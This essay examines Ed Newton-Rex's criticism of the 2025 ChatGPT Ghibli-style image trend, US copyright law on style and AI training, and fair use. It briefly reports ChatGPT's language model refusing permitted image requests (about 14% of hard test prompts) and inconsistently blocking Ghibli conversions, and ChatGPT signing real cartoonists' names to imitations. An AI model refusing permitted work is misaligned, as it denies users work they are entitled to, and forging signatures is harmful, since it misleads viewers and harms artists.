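# Ed Newton-Rex on the 2025 Ghibli-style image trend and the imitation of artists' styles

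## The March 2025 trend and what Newton-Rex said about it

In the last week of March 2025, users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, filled social media with images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Many had asked ChatGPT to redraw an ordinary photograph or internet meme as a soft cartoon that looked hand-painted. Plenty of people loved the images, but others thought a technology company was exploiting artists' work. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who campaigns against training AI on creative work without permission, was one of the sharper critics.

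### How the trend spread

OpenAI released the tool on Tuesday 25 March. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced it as the default image generator in ChatGPT for free users and most paying ones, with business and education accounts to follow. Users could upload a picture, describe the change they wanted in ordinary words, and get a new version in about a minute.

One of them was Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur who lives near Aachen in Germany. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reported that Lingeswaran uploaded a photo of a pet cat, Mali, asked for the Ghibli style, and got an anime cat that still looked like Mali. Other users converted images of the Turkish Olympic pistol shooter Yusuf Dikec or "Disaster Girl", the meme of a small child half-smiling in front of a burning house.

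Grimmer subjects followed, including a plane hitting the twin towers, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the 1968 photograph of a South Vietnamese general shooting a captive, according to the Washington Post's *AI generated Ghibli images go viral as OpenAI loosens its rules* (2025). The White House joined in, posting on its official X account a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman being arrested by an immigration officer. The account said she was a real person and a fentanyl dealer.

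Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture on X to a Ghibli-style portrait of himself. He later said the company had to slow access because so many people were using the tool. OpenAI refused requests for the style of a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles", and it praised what users had made. Studio Ghibli and its North American distributor did not answer reporters' requests for comment that week.

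### What Miyazaki had seen in 2016

In March 2025, critics of the trend shared a quotation from Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder and best-known director, as a verdict on AI art: "I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself." Miyazaki said this in a 2016 television documentary, about something rather different that he had been watching.

NHK, the Japanese broadcaster, showed the documentary on 13 November 2016, according to *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'* (Loveridge, 2016). In the scene, Nobuo Kawakami, the head of the technology company Dwango, presents an experiment by the company's AI laboratory. The Tokyo Reporter's *Hayao Miyazaki blasts animators on NHK over AI-generated ‘zombie’ clip* gives the fullest account. The laboratory had a computer model of a human body and a program that learned to move it faster. The program did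 not account for pain or the importance of the head, so the figure ended up dragging itself along using its head as a foot. Kawakami suggested that the movement might suit a zombie game. Miyazaki responded by describing a disabled friend who struggles even to give a high five. He said that the people who made such things gave no thought to pain, and he wanted nothing like it near the studio's own work.

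The remark was about software that generates movement for a 3D figure, and Miyazaki was objecting to treating a damaged-looking body as entertainment. Nobody had shown him a program that imitated Ghibli's drawings. Anime News Network made the same correction in 2025 and noted that Miyazaki had not commented publicly on the ChatGPT trend. The English wording of the remark also varies, and The Tokyo Reporter has the milder "some sort of insult toward life".

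One part of the documentary comes closer to the events of 2025. The producer Toshio Suzuki asked the Dwango team what their goal was, and one of them replied that they wanted a machine that could draw like a person. The programme then cut to Miyazaki at the drawing board, saying that the last day of Earth felt close and that people were losing their confidence. An editor joined those shots, so they are weaker evidence than a direct reply would be. Miyazaki would probably have disliked the ChatGPT pictures, but this is a guess. The same documentary also followed his work on a computer-animated short about a caterpillar, so he did not reject computers altogether.

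### Newton-Rex's work before the trend

Newton-Rex had worked in the AI industry for years before the trend. In 2010 he started work on Jukedeck, one of the first startups to generate music with AI. Its website let a customer choose a genre, instruments and a length, and produced an original track in about 20 seconds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought the company in 2019. *Ed Newton-Rex*, a short profile from King's College London, says he next led ByteDance's AI music laboratory, then product for TikTok in Europe, and later the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. That team built Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed recordings, whose rights-holders received a share of its revenue.

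He announced his resignation from Stability AI on 15 November 2023 (Complete Music Update, 2023). The company had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Newton-Rex rejected that view in *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, chiefly because the resulting models can produce work that competes with the work they were trained on. In the same statement he called himself "a supporter of generative AI" and said he had worked on it for 13 years. He evidently did not object to machine-made music itself, since Jukedeck had sold it.

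In 2024 he founded a non-profit, Fairly Trained, so that customers could tell AI companies that obtain consent for their training data from companies that claim to need none. The conditions for its first certificate appear in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*. Every item of training data must fall into one of these categories:

- material that a party with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract
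- material under an open licence that suits the use
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns.

These conditions cover where the data came from, not whether the finished model can imitate anyone's style. A generator trained only on licensed paintings could meet them and still produce pictures that looked much like a living painter's.

### His comments in March 2025

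Newton-Rex's first known comment on the trend was a post on X, which LunarCrush's *Ed Newton-Rex*, an automated collection of his posts, dates to 04:16 UTC on 27 March (the evening of 26 March in California). The Daily Dot's *AI turned war photos into Ghibli scenes* reproduced the text. "The entire AI Studio Ghibli thing is awful", he wrote, but "by far the worst part" was the people "actively celebrating" that it would sadden or anger Miyazaki. He added that Silicon Valley "has never been in a worse place" and that it was sickening to watch "the artist-hate spread".

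In another post on 27 March he wrote of "obvious and egregious IP [intellectual property] theft". That month he also used the phrase "takeoff moment for AI protests". AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a sudden, rapid rise in what machines can do, and he applied it to protests against AI. Web searches turn up no remark of his from March or April 2025 on whether copyright protects a style, or should, so his view on this at the time is unknown.

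The posts are short, and they run together complaints that need different evidence.

Newton-Rex's complaint about contempt for an artist is aimed more at other users of X than at OpenAI. Jeering at Miyazaki's presumed distress would have been just as unpleasant if OpenAI had paid to license every frame Ghibli ever drew. The mistake about the 2016 documentary barely weakens this complaint, because the people he condemned believed that Miyazaki would hate the pictures and enjoyed the thought. The Daily Dot also described users revelling in the idea. However, nobody seems to have counted them, and a handful of gloating posts is weak evidence for a judgement on the whole of Silicon Valley.

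**Unlicensed use of work.** "Theft" is a moral word. A court would ask about infringement: whether OpenAI had copied Ghibli's films or stills, whether it had a licence, and, if not, whether the law excused the copying. In March 2025 there was little public evidence on any of this. OpenAI did not answer when the Associated Press (O'Brien and Parvini) asked about a licence. The Washington Post noted that the big AI companies do not disclose what went into particular models, and that datasets of Ghibli films and stills are easy to find online. Anime News Network argued that imitations this convincing could only come from training on thousands of frames of the films. That inference is reasonable, but "only" is too strong, because a model could also learn a good part of the look from posters and fan drawings. Newton-Rex may well have been right about what OpenAI did, but in calling it "obvious"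 he claimed more than outsiders could show.

**Harm to working people.** This is the faintest of the complaints in the March posts. Newton-Rex put it far more plainly in his 2023 resignation statement, where he wrote that companies were training models on creators' work that "may replace" those creators. An illustrator who draws pets for a fee has more to fear from a free cartoon of Mali than Studio Ghibli does. The Washington Post recalled that artists had made similar complaints in late 2022, when the app Lensa sold people AI portraits of themselves in painterly styles. It is hard to say how much work the Ghibli pictures displaced, because most people who converted a selfie for fun would probably never have commissioned a drawing. This complaint, too, could apply to a company that had licensed everything it trained on.

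Other critics mixed the complaints in a similar way. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing the makers of other image generators, told the Associated Press that companies like OpenAI do not care about artists' work or livelihoods. She also objected that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products, which is closer to a trademark complaint than a copyright one.

### Copying in training and copying in a picture

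The phrase "IP theft" could describe either of two events, which happen at different times and leave different evidence.

Training comes first. A developer collects a very large number of images and their accompanying text by copying them. A program then runs over the copies many times. At each step it makes a prediction about the material, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model will produce, so that the next prediction is closer. OpenAI said in its announcement that it trained on "the joint distribution of online images and text", which means the model learned which images tend to go with which words, and with one another. If many pictures accompanied by the word "Ghibli" share rounded faces, huge summer clouds and watercolour greens, the parameters come to link the word with those features. The model would still work if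 the developer deleted every copy after training.

An output is the picture that the model produces later, in answer to a user's request. The model computes a new image from its parameters and from whatever the user has supplied. Sobel (2024), in the law review article *Elements of Style*, rejects the "collage machine" picture, in which the software looks up film frames and pastes pieces of them together. In the portrait of Mali, the likeness to a particular cat came from Lingeswaran's photograph, and the look of the drawing came from training. The result may not closely resemble any Ghibli frame. In other cases it will, because a model can memorise images that appeared often in its training data, or because the user asks for a famous character by name.

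Copyright law treats training a model and generating a picture separately. For training, the issue is whether somebody copied works, and whether permission or a legal exception covered the copying. The evidence is mostly in the developer's records, and one could settle the matter without looking at any output. For an output, the issue is whether the picture contains protected expression, which is the particular form an author gave to a work. Copyright does not protect ideas, methods or general style. The evidence is the picture itself, which can be tested by comparing it with the older work.

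Josh Weigensberg, a partner at the law firm Pryor Cashman, distinguished two questions when he spoke to the Associated Press during the week of the trend. The first was whether OpenAI had trained on the films and whether it had a licence to do so. The second was whether somebody could freeze a frame of *Howl's Moving Castle* and find the same or very similar elements in the model's output.

For example, a company might copy every Ghibli film without permission and train a model on them. If a user then asks for a picture of a tractor and the result takes nothing from the films, the company still has to justify the copies it made.

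For example, a company might train a model only on pictures it has licensed. If a user then uploads a still from *Spirited Away* and asks for a sharper version, the output reproduces a frame of the film even though the training was properly licensed.

The argument that "nobody owns a style" therefore addresses outputs, not the copying done in training. Proof of unlicensed training would not by itself make the portrait of Mali infringing. Newton-Rex most likely meant training when he wrote of theft, since he had left a job over training and his organisation's certificate depends on the source of the data, but the phrase could cover outputs too.

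## Imitating a style and copying a work

The most common reply to critics of the trend was that nobody owns a style. Andrés Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, described the exchange on his blog, TechnoLlama. One side accused OpenAI of stealing Ghibli's work, and the other answered that copyright does not cover styles and that fair use excused everything anyway. The point about styles is mostly right under US law, but it does not settle the matter, because a picture can borrow much more than a style.

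### Where the law draws the line

Style here means the general manner of a body of work, including its palette, line, mood and typical subjects, as distinct from any one picture or character. Protected expression is the form an author gave to a particular work, such as the composition of one frame or the design of one creature.

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, as published on GovInfo, excludes from copyright any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes or illustrates it. The word "style" does not appear in it, so courts have had to decide whether a style is more like an idea or the expression of one.

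The leading case, *Baker v. Selden* (1879), concerned a method of bookkeeping. The Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining the method gave no exclusive right to the method itself. The Court gave the example of a treatise on perspective. Its author could have copyright in the treatise, but anyone could still draw in perspective, even if nobody had known the technique before the book came out. Buccafusco (2025), in *Copyrighting Style*, takes this to mean that a manner of drawing is a technique, and that only a patent could give someone control of it. Copyright does, however, cover a particular landscape drawn in perspective.

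Copyright law distinguishes imitating a style from copying a work because it aims both to reward authors with control over what they made and to leave ideas and techniques free for others to use. There is also a practical reason. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* cites a standard treatise on how hard it would be to define the scope of an artist's right to a style that isn't tied to a particular work.

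Courts have not applied the line consistently. Buccafusco found that the federal courts that had considered style were about evenly split. In 2023 a California court called style an unprotectable idea "no matter how creative". In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York court called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". That case concerned a film poster that imitated Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan looming over a shrunken world. According to *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style*, an essay from Authors Alliance, a US non-profit for authors, the poster shared the cover's whimsical style but also repeated its perspective, layout and even the oddities in its shadows. Steinberg won, but the decision did not rest on style alone.

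Buccafusco concludes that style is both idea and expression. He proposes that a new work should infringe only if it copies both an older work's manner and its subject. Sobel thinks the slogan "You can't copyright style" is meaningless at best and more likely wrong, because copyright protects some of what people call style.

### Four pictures

Substantial similarity is the US test of whether a new work takes enough protected expression from an older one to infringe. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* describes a two-part test, and a claim has to succeed on both parts. The extrinsic part compares the objective features of the two works, while the intrinsic part depends on whether an ordinary person would find them similar. Courts also discount stock elements of a genre, such as a shootout in a Western or the large, expressive features of cartoon faces.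 Sobel warns that the test is erratic and that judges find it especially hard to apply to images, so the results described below are likely but not certain.

When ChatGPT redraws a family photograph in a Ghibli-like style, the people, their poses and the composition come from the photograph, while the soft colours, simple rounded features and perhaps a painted sky come from the films. A court would probably treat most of the elements from the films as technique or stock features of cartoons, which would leave little to compare with any particular frame. An ordinary viewer might well say that the picture looks like Ghibli, but the studio would have to name a work that the picture copies. Buccafusco's proposal leads to the same result, since Ghibli never drew this family.

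The photographer whose picture is converted may have a better claim than Ghibli. Guadamuz gives the example of the "distracted boyfriend" meme, a photograph with a copyright owner. A cartoon version keeps the photograph's composition, so the photographer could sue the user who converted it. Users who convert their own snapshots don't face this risk, but those who convert a wedding photographer's pictures might.

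Now suppose the user asks for Totoro, a huge grey forest spirit with pointed ears and a pale belly marked with chevrons, to stand behind the children. Copyright can cover a distinctive character, so a court would compare the figure in the picture with the Totoro of the film. An entirely new family and garden would help the user very little if the picture contains nearly all of Totoro's design. Drawing him in another style might not help either. Creative Commons points out that comic artists draw Spider-Man in very different ways, yet he is still the same character in the same red and blue suit.

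Ghibli would have its easiest case against a near copy of a film frame. Such a picture repeats the composition, figures, background and colours, so it takes both the manner and the subject and would probably meet both parts of the test. Authors Alliance compares this to *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), about a book that put *Star Trek* into the world of Dr. Seuss. The appeals court found infringement and noted that the makers had copied the characters' placements and poses, and "every red hatch mark" over a pair of figures holding hands.

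Some pictures fall between the redrawn photograph and the copied frame. Tesla showed an AI-generated image of a man in a long coat looking out over orange-lit ruins at one of its events, and Alcon Entertainment, which holds rights in *Blade Runner 2049*, sued. Authors Alliance thinks the image consists largely of elements that copyright does not cover and that the claim should eventually fail. But the judge let the claim proceed in a tentative ruling, on the theory that somebody had fed material from the film into the generator, which depends on how the image was made as well as how it looks.

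The last picture is a human animator's original drawing in the Ghibli style, showing people and places that appear in no Ghibli film. It takes the same things from Ghibli as the redrawn family photograph and is lawful for the same reason. Buccafusco's article opens with a similar comparison. A painter, Leo, studies the work of an older artist, Frida, then paints his own hometown in her style. In a second version, Leo has an AI model produce the picture. Buccafusco thinks Leo should not lose in either version, because Frida never painted that town. Any legal difference between the human drawing and the machine's picture probably comes from the training, when a developer copied the works.

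All of this is US law, and it leaves aside defences such as fair use, which might excuse some pictures of Totoro. Guadamuz doubted that Ghibli would sue, but expected that if it did, it would sue in Japan, where the lack of a parody exception might make a claim over outputs easier. He also thought that the infringer would usually be the user, not OpenAI. That may understate OpenAI's legal risk, because US law can also hold someone liable for knowingly inducing or contributing to another person's infringement, as the Copyright Office notes.

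### OpenAI's rule on living artists and studios

OpenAI set its own rule, which follows neither the statute nor the cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the new tool on 25 March, describes a refusal that triggers when a user asks for the style of a living artist. It attributes the refusal to "important questions and concerns within the creative community" about images that resemble an artist's work when the prompt contains the artist's name. OpenAI called this a "conservative approach" while it learned how creative people used the tool. It added the exception for "broader studio styles" in its statement to reporters that week.

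The addendum does not present the refusal as a legal duty. In TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli craze a copyright timebomb?*, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thought the decision was sensible: "Not because it's copyright infringement, but because people don't like that."

The obvious objection is that Miyazaki is a living artist, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in the first week in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*. Creative Bloq noted that ChatGPT should in theory refuse a prompt that names Miyazaki and accept one that names Studio Ghibli, although the user probably wants the same picture. Ghibli's look is the work of many painters, animators and directors, as OpenAI could reply, but the pictures that spread in March looked like Miyazaki's films in particular. If the aim was to spare living artists from seeing a machine imitate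 them, a rule based on names fails in one of the best-known cases in the world.

There was also confusion in the first days over what ChatGPT blocked. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, reported on 27 March that OpenAI had halted the trend, but based this on the living-artist refusal in the addendum. OpenAI had published that refusal before the trend took off, so it was not a reaction to the Ghibli pictures. Jackson noted that similar wording was already in the 2023 system card for DALL-E 3, an earlier image generator.

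Nolan found that the free version of ChatGPT refused a Ghibli request on policy grounds. The same article quotes Altman promising that free users would get the new generator "soon", so this test may well have used the older one. Users had told Creative Bloq that the older free version refused Ghibli requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* first reported that OpenAI had disabled the style. The Decoder then corrected the story because its own tests had produced both warnings and Ghibli-style pictures. It suggested that the warnings might be a quirk of the language model rather than a deliberate ban.

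OpenAI's test results make that explanation plausible. In ChatGPT, a language model processes the request first and can refuse it before the image generator runs. On difficult prompts from outside testers, OpenAI's filters alone wrongly refused about 6% of permitted requests. With the language model's refusals added, the figure was about 14%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, both figures were below 1%. None of these tests was about Ghibli, but they show that the language model sometimes refused requests that OpenAI's policy allowed.

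Refusals continued into April. Asia Economy's *ChatGPT Image Generation Requests Automatically Blocked* reported that some users could no longer convert an uploaded photograph into the Ghibli style, but could get a similar picture by describing the photograph. Most likely, OpenAI never banned the style outright and its enforcement was inconsistent.

It is unclear whether the living-artist rule still applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has no section on artists' styles, though the company may have kept the rule without describing it.

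### Whether a style should have protection

Authors Alliance uses Miyazaki's career to argue that style should remain free for anyone to use. He had worked in animation for more than twenty years before he co-founded Studio Ghibli in 1985. If styles could be owned, an earlier employer might have held the rights to his and stopped him from using it at the new studio. The same could happen to a novelist who changes publisher or a musician who changes label. Authors Alliance also expects that companies would rush to claim styles and artists would become afraid of making work too similar to one another's.

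Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of the same name, adds two examples of work that might never have existed if someone had held rights over the styles of anime or grunge. The American series *Avatar: The Last Airbender* looks enough like anime that people often take it for a Japanese show. The band Silverchair sounded at times like a mix of Nirvana and Pearl Jam.

The opposing argument concerns speed and scale. Artists and their organisations told the Copyright Office that time and labour had always limited human imitators, while a generator can produce an almost unlimited number of works in a named artist's style. An anonymous artist reported that, on 29 November 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style. Creative Commons opposes a style right but acknowledges the worry, citing a count of at least 93,000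 uses of the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, to make images with Stable Diffusion. If anyone can generate an image in his style in seconds, fewer people may pay him to make one.

The Copyright Office took these harms seriously but declined to recommend federal protection for style "at this time", and said it might reconsider if existing law proved inadequate. Adobe has proposed a narrower right that would let artists sue anyone who uses AI to intentionally imitate their personal style for commercial gain.

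The Miyazaki example seems decisive against a general right over style. Such a right would give power mostly to employers and could forbid the human animator's drawing. Adobe's proposal avoids much of this because it would leave people free to imitate by hand, but it would still need a workable way to distinguish one artist's style from a genre. It might also not cover most of the Ghibli pictures, which people made for fun, unless it counted OpenAI's sale of the service as the commercial gain.

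### Beyond the style rule

Several lawyers said during the trend that the rule on style was only a starting point. Pryor Cashman partner Weigensberg agreed that style is not copyrightable "at the 30,000-foot view". But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*, he added that people sometimes use "style" to mean discrete elements of a work, which can support a claim. In GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, Georgetown law professor Kristelia Garcia worried about a model that had trained on a lot of Ghibli material and was producing substantially similar pictures.

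Trade mark and unfair competition law cover a different wrong, misleading people about where something came from. Chris Mammen, an intellectual property litigator, told TechRadar that presenting an AI picture as a Studio Ghibli product could count as false designation of origin. A seller who labels prints "official Studio Ghibli art" would run that risk, but a user who posts a selfie and says ChatGPT drew it probably would not, because nobody would think the studio had made it.

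Karla Ortiz's complaint that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products is closer to a claim of false endorsement. To win such a claim, Ghibli would need to show that people were likely to believe it had approved or sponsored the tool. OpenAI's description of the pictures as "fan creations" suggests that it had not, though some customers may have assumed the two companies had a deal.

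A forged signature makes a stronger case. In *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, May (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT had been putting real cartoonists' names on imitation *New Yorker* cartoons. One of them, of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, carried Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER". Even if others are free to use Loper's style, a viewer could reasonably think he drew the cartoon.

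Some US states also give people a right of publicity, or control over commercial use of their identity. The Copyright Office thinks this right might protect a style closely associated with an individual performer. But its examples involve athletes and singers, and a New York federal court has refused to extend that state's statute to a "style of performance". Miyazaki would be making a new kind of claim if he used the right of publicity to protect a way of drawing.

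### What is left of Newton-Rex's complaints

Even if style is entirely free to imitate, Newton-Rex's disgust at people who enjoyed the thought of Miyazaki's distress still stands, because it never depended on copyright. His objection to unlicensed training also stands, since it concerns the copies that a developer makes before anyone asks for a picture. But "IP theft" would be the wrong term for outputs like the redrawn family photograph, though it might be right for Totoro or the copied frame.

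His complaint about competition still holds, but in a weaker form. An illustrator can lose work to a cheap imitation, but if anyone may imitate a style, that loss is not by itself a copyright wrong. There must also be something else, such as the unlicensed use of that illustrator's pictures. Newton-Rex usually objects to the competition and the unlicensed use together. In *A Q&A with AI regulator Ed Newton-Rex*, an email interview with Aversano, he said that a company exploits artists when, without their consent, it trains a model on their work to make a rival product.

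Newton-Rex's comments in the same interview also apply to the human animator. He said that people create knowing that others will learn from their work, and that this has been "priced in" for hundreds of years. He argued that they did not agree to billion-dollar companies using their work to build competing products, and that a model could replace the demand for a whole catalogue of music, which no human learner could do. His argument concerns who may learn from a work and on what scale. He did not say in the interview whether artists should have rights over a style.

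## Training on artists' work without permission

Newton-Rex gave no argument for the word "theft" in March 2025, but he had already set one out elsewhere. It appears in his resignation statement of November 2023, which the blog The Trichordist reposted as *Must Read Post by @ednewtonrex on Why He Resigned from Stability AI*, and in an October 2024 talk, *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*. It runs roughly like this:

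- To train a model, a company copies whole works.
- The people who made the works did not agree to this.
- The model then produces new work that competes with the originals and with the people behind them.
- Such training is therefore not fair use, and it is wrong whatever the courts decide.

Newton-Rex's legal argument relied on one of the factors US courts weigh in deciding fair use, the effect of a use on the market for the original. His moral argument does not depend on the legal one. He wrote that fair use "wasn't designed with generative AI in mind", and that society has arranged for creators to live off copyright, so a company should ask before using their work to build something that may replace them.

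### Copying and Ghibli's films

Few people dispute that training involves copying. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training, concluded that developers usually copy entire works.

People disagree more about what stays in the model after training. The non-profit Public Knowledge told the Office that Stable Diffusion's parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, while the images in one training dataset take up around 80,000. The model can't contain all of those images, but it may contain some. In a January 2026 post collected by LunarCrush, Newton-Rex cited a Stanford paper in which researchers extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from a version of Anthropic's model Claude. The Office thinks a model's parameters can themselves infringe, but only if they retain substantial protected expression.

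It is less clear what OpenAI copied from Studio Ghibli. Guadamuz, on TechnoLlama, called it "incontrovertible" that the company had used large numbers of screenshots, but he inferred this from the pictures. OpenAI describes its training data only in broad categories, such as public information on the internet and material from partners. Techstrong's *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) argued that a publisher cannot tell from these categories whether OpenAI used its articles. A film studio cannot tell whether OpenAI used its films, either.

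There is better evidence about books. Newton-Rex pointed to a November 2025 court opinion, according to which OpenAI's lawyer admitted that a dataset used for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from LibGen, a pirate library. This shows that OpenAI has been willing to train on unlicensed work, but it concerns text and much older models. Ghibli stills were very likely in the image generator's training data, but it is much less certain that OpenAI copied whole films. Guadamuz notes that fans have been posting screenshots and GIFs for years: "We are the infringers." A fan's upload doesn't give OpenAI a licence, but it may explain how the company got the images without copying them from a DVD.

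### Permission and human learning

OpenAI did not mention a licence from Studio Ghibli when reporters asked, and a trade body that represents the studio later objected to unauthorised training. The usual reply is that OpenAI needed no permission, because people learn from each other's work without asking. The University of Florida's *The US Copyright Office is wrong about AI* (2025) makes this case, arguing that nobody calls it infringement when a person learns facts or ideas from an authorised copy, and that AI should have the same freedom. On this view, courts should look at how people use an AI system, not at how a company built it.

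Newton-Rex calls the comparison between AI training and human learning "preposterous". He argues that artists expect other people to learn from their work, but don't expect companies to use it to build rival products. He adds that human learners often pay for books and lessons, which supports other creators. To illustrate the scale of AI output, he cited estimates that some image generators produce 2.5 million images a day.

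He has since relied on the Copyright Office, which rejected the comparison for two reasons. The first is that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. For example, it would not allow a student to copy every book in a library for their education. The second is that people retain imperfect impressions of what they see, while training uses perfect copies and produces a model that creates "at superhuman speed and scale".

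The library example is a good answer to anyone who thinks training is acceptable simply because it is called "learning". It works less well against a developer that bought its copies or used pictures anyone can view online for free. Scale seems the more important difference, but it matters because of competition, not because software can't learn. Newton-Rex also correctly points out that training involves cleaning data and minimising a "loss", a numerical measure of error, but an illustrator who lost work to a model would mind about as much if it had learned in a more human way.

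Another objection is that asking permission is impractical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, says that today's systems need very large collections, probably of millions of works, and that finding all the owners would be daunting for the richest companies and impossible for small ones. Newton-Rex answered in his talk that AI companies and rights-holders had signed 27 major deals in the previous year. He added that Fairly Trained had certified 18 companies, and that small startups often paid a share of revenue instead of a large upfront fee. This shows that licensing can work for music and voice models, but it is weaker evidence for a general image generator, which has to draw anything a user can describe. Newton-Rex said licensed models would end up "just as capable, just as powerful", but gave no comparison to support this.

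### Evidence of competition

In his talk, Newton-Rex gave the example of Kelly McKernan, who had made a living from art for ten years. He said McKernan's income fell by 33% "almost overnight" in 2022, after a developer trained a popular image model on a dataset that included McKernan's work. The example covers only one artist and includes no comparison with similar artists whose work was not in the dataset.

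He also cited a white paper by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, on how job postings had changed since ChatGPT came out. Upwork reported that generative AI had reduced demand for writing tasks by 8%, and by 18% for what it called lower-value tasks. Publishers Weekly, reporting on a talk he gave in Washington in 2025, gave 18% as the drop for more complex writing. The transcript of the earlier talk is probably right, since routine text is easier to automate. Publishers Weekly also reported that graphic design postings fell by 18% after image generators appeared. Job postings do not measure income, and a simple before-and-after comparison would also reflect other changes in the economy.

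In October 2025 he recommended a paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They had AI models and writers from leading creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in short passages, which readers then compared without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only received instructions. After the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's imitations. The AI text was also 99.7% cheaper to produce. This is the best evidence he cites that copying an author's work can produce a better imitation of that author. But the study tested short passages, while people buy whole novels, and ordinary ChatGPT users don't train the model further on one author's works.

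In February 2026 Newton-Rex shared a survey of British creatives in which 58% of photographers said they had lost work to AI, 32% of illustrators said they had lost commissions, and 86% of authors said AI had reduced their earnings. The respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and people who feel harmed may be more likely to answer.

Newton-Rex has also cited figures from the streaming service Deezer, where 34% of newly uploaded songs were AI-generated in November 2025. This percentage doesn't measure how much people listen to AI-generated music.

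According to Newton-Rex, court documents include a text in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that models would outcompete the people whose work they were trained on in the long run, and that it would be fair to share profits with those people.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that generative AI competes with some writers and artists, especially for cheap routine work. But apart from the experiment with the 50 authors, they do little to show how much of the harm comes from unlicensed training, since a licensed model of the same quality would presumably take the same jobs. None of them measures the effect of the Ghibli trend.

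### Market dilution

Fair use requires a court to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market or value. Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character.

The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset will often be transformative. But if a developer trained an image model further on pictures from a popular animated series, then offered it for making images of the characters, the Office says it would be "hard to see the use as transformative". ChatGPT's image generator is somewhere between these two cases, since it can draw Ghibli-like pictures but also diagrams and logos.

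The traditional kind of market harm is substitution, where someone gets a copy instead of buying the original. A cartoon of the user's family is not a substitute for *Spirited Away*. Under the broader theory of market dilution, a model can harm the market for works by flooding it with competing material, even when no output copies a protected work. In the Office's example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but pointed out that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market.

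Copyright doesn't protect style, but imitating a style can still matter in law because the developer has to justify the copying it did in training. A court could count the commissions an illustrator lost to stylistic imitations as harm from that copying, even though each imitation might be lawful on its own. This wouldn't give the illustrator a right to stop a human imitator who had made no unlicensed copies. The Office said that stylistic imitation made possible by training may harm a creator's market. Its report also quotes Newton-Rex, who had sent the Office his argument about competition in December 2023.

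Two federal judges in California reached different views of dilution in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works, and held that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

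In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. He thought the dilution theory was sound and would often defeat a fair use defence. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Lee (2025), a law professor who discussed both rulings in testimony to the US Senate, thought the judges were right about transformative purpose.

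Newton-Rex's argument about fair use is much closer to Chhabria's reasoning than to Alsup's. But Newton-Rex has said that data is hardly needed because the competition is obvious, and a plaintiff who relied on that claim would have lost in Chhabria's court.

### The case for allowing unlicensed training

EFF argues that copyright has never given authors control over works that don't copy theirs. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) quotes its warning that the dilution theory would let rights-holders suppress competition by claiming "broad ownership over tropes, genres, styles, and so on". If the law deliberately leaves style free, it seems odd to treat the results as harm.

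In the Google Books case, an appeals court accepted that showing short snippets might cost an author some sales, for instance to readers who only wanted one fact. It did not count those losses, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A court could treat sales lost to an imitation of a style the same way. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, also criticises the Copyright Office for endorsing a new and untested theory.

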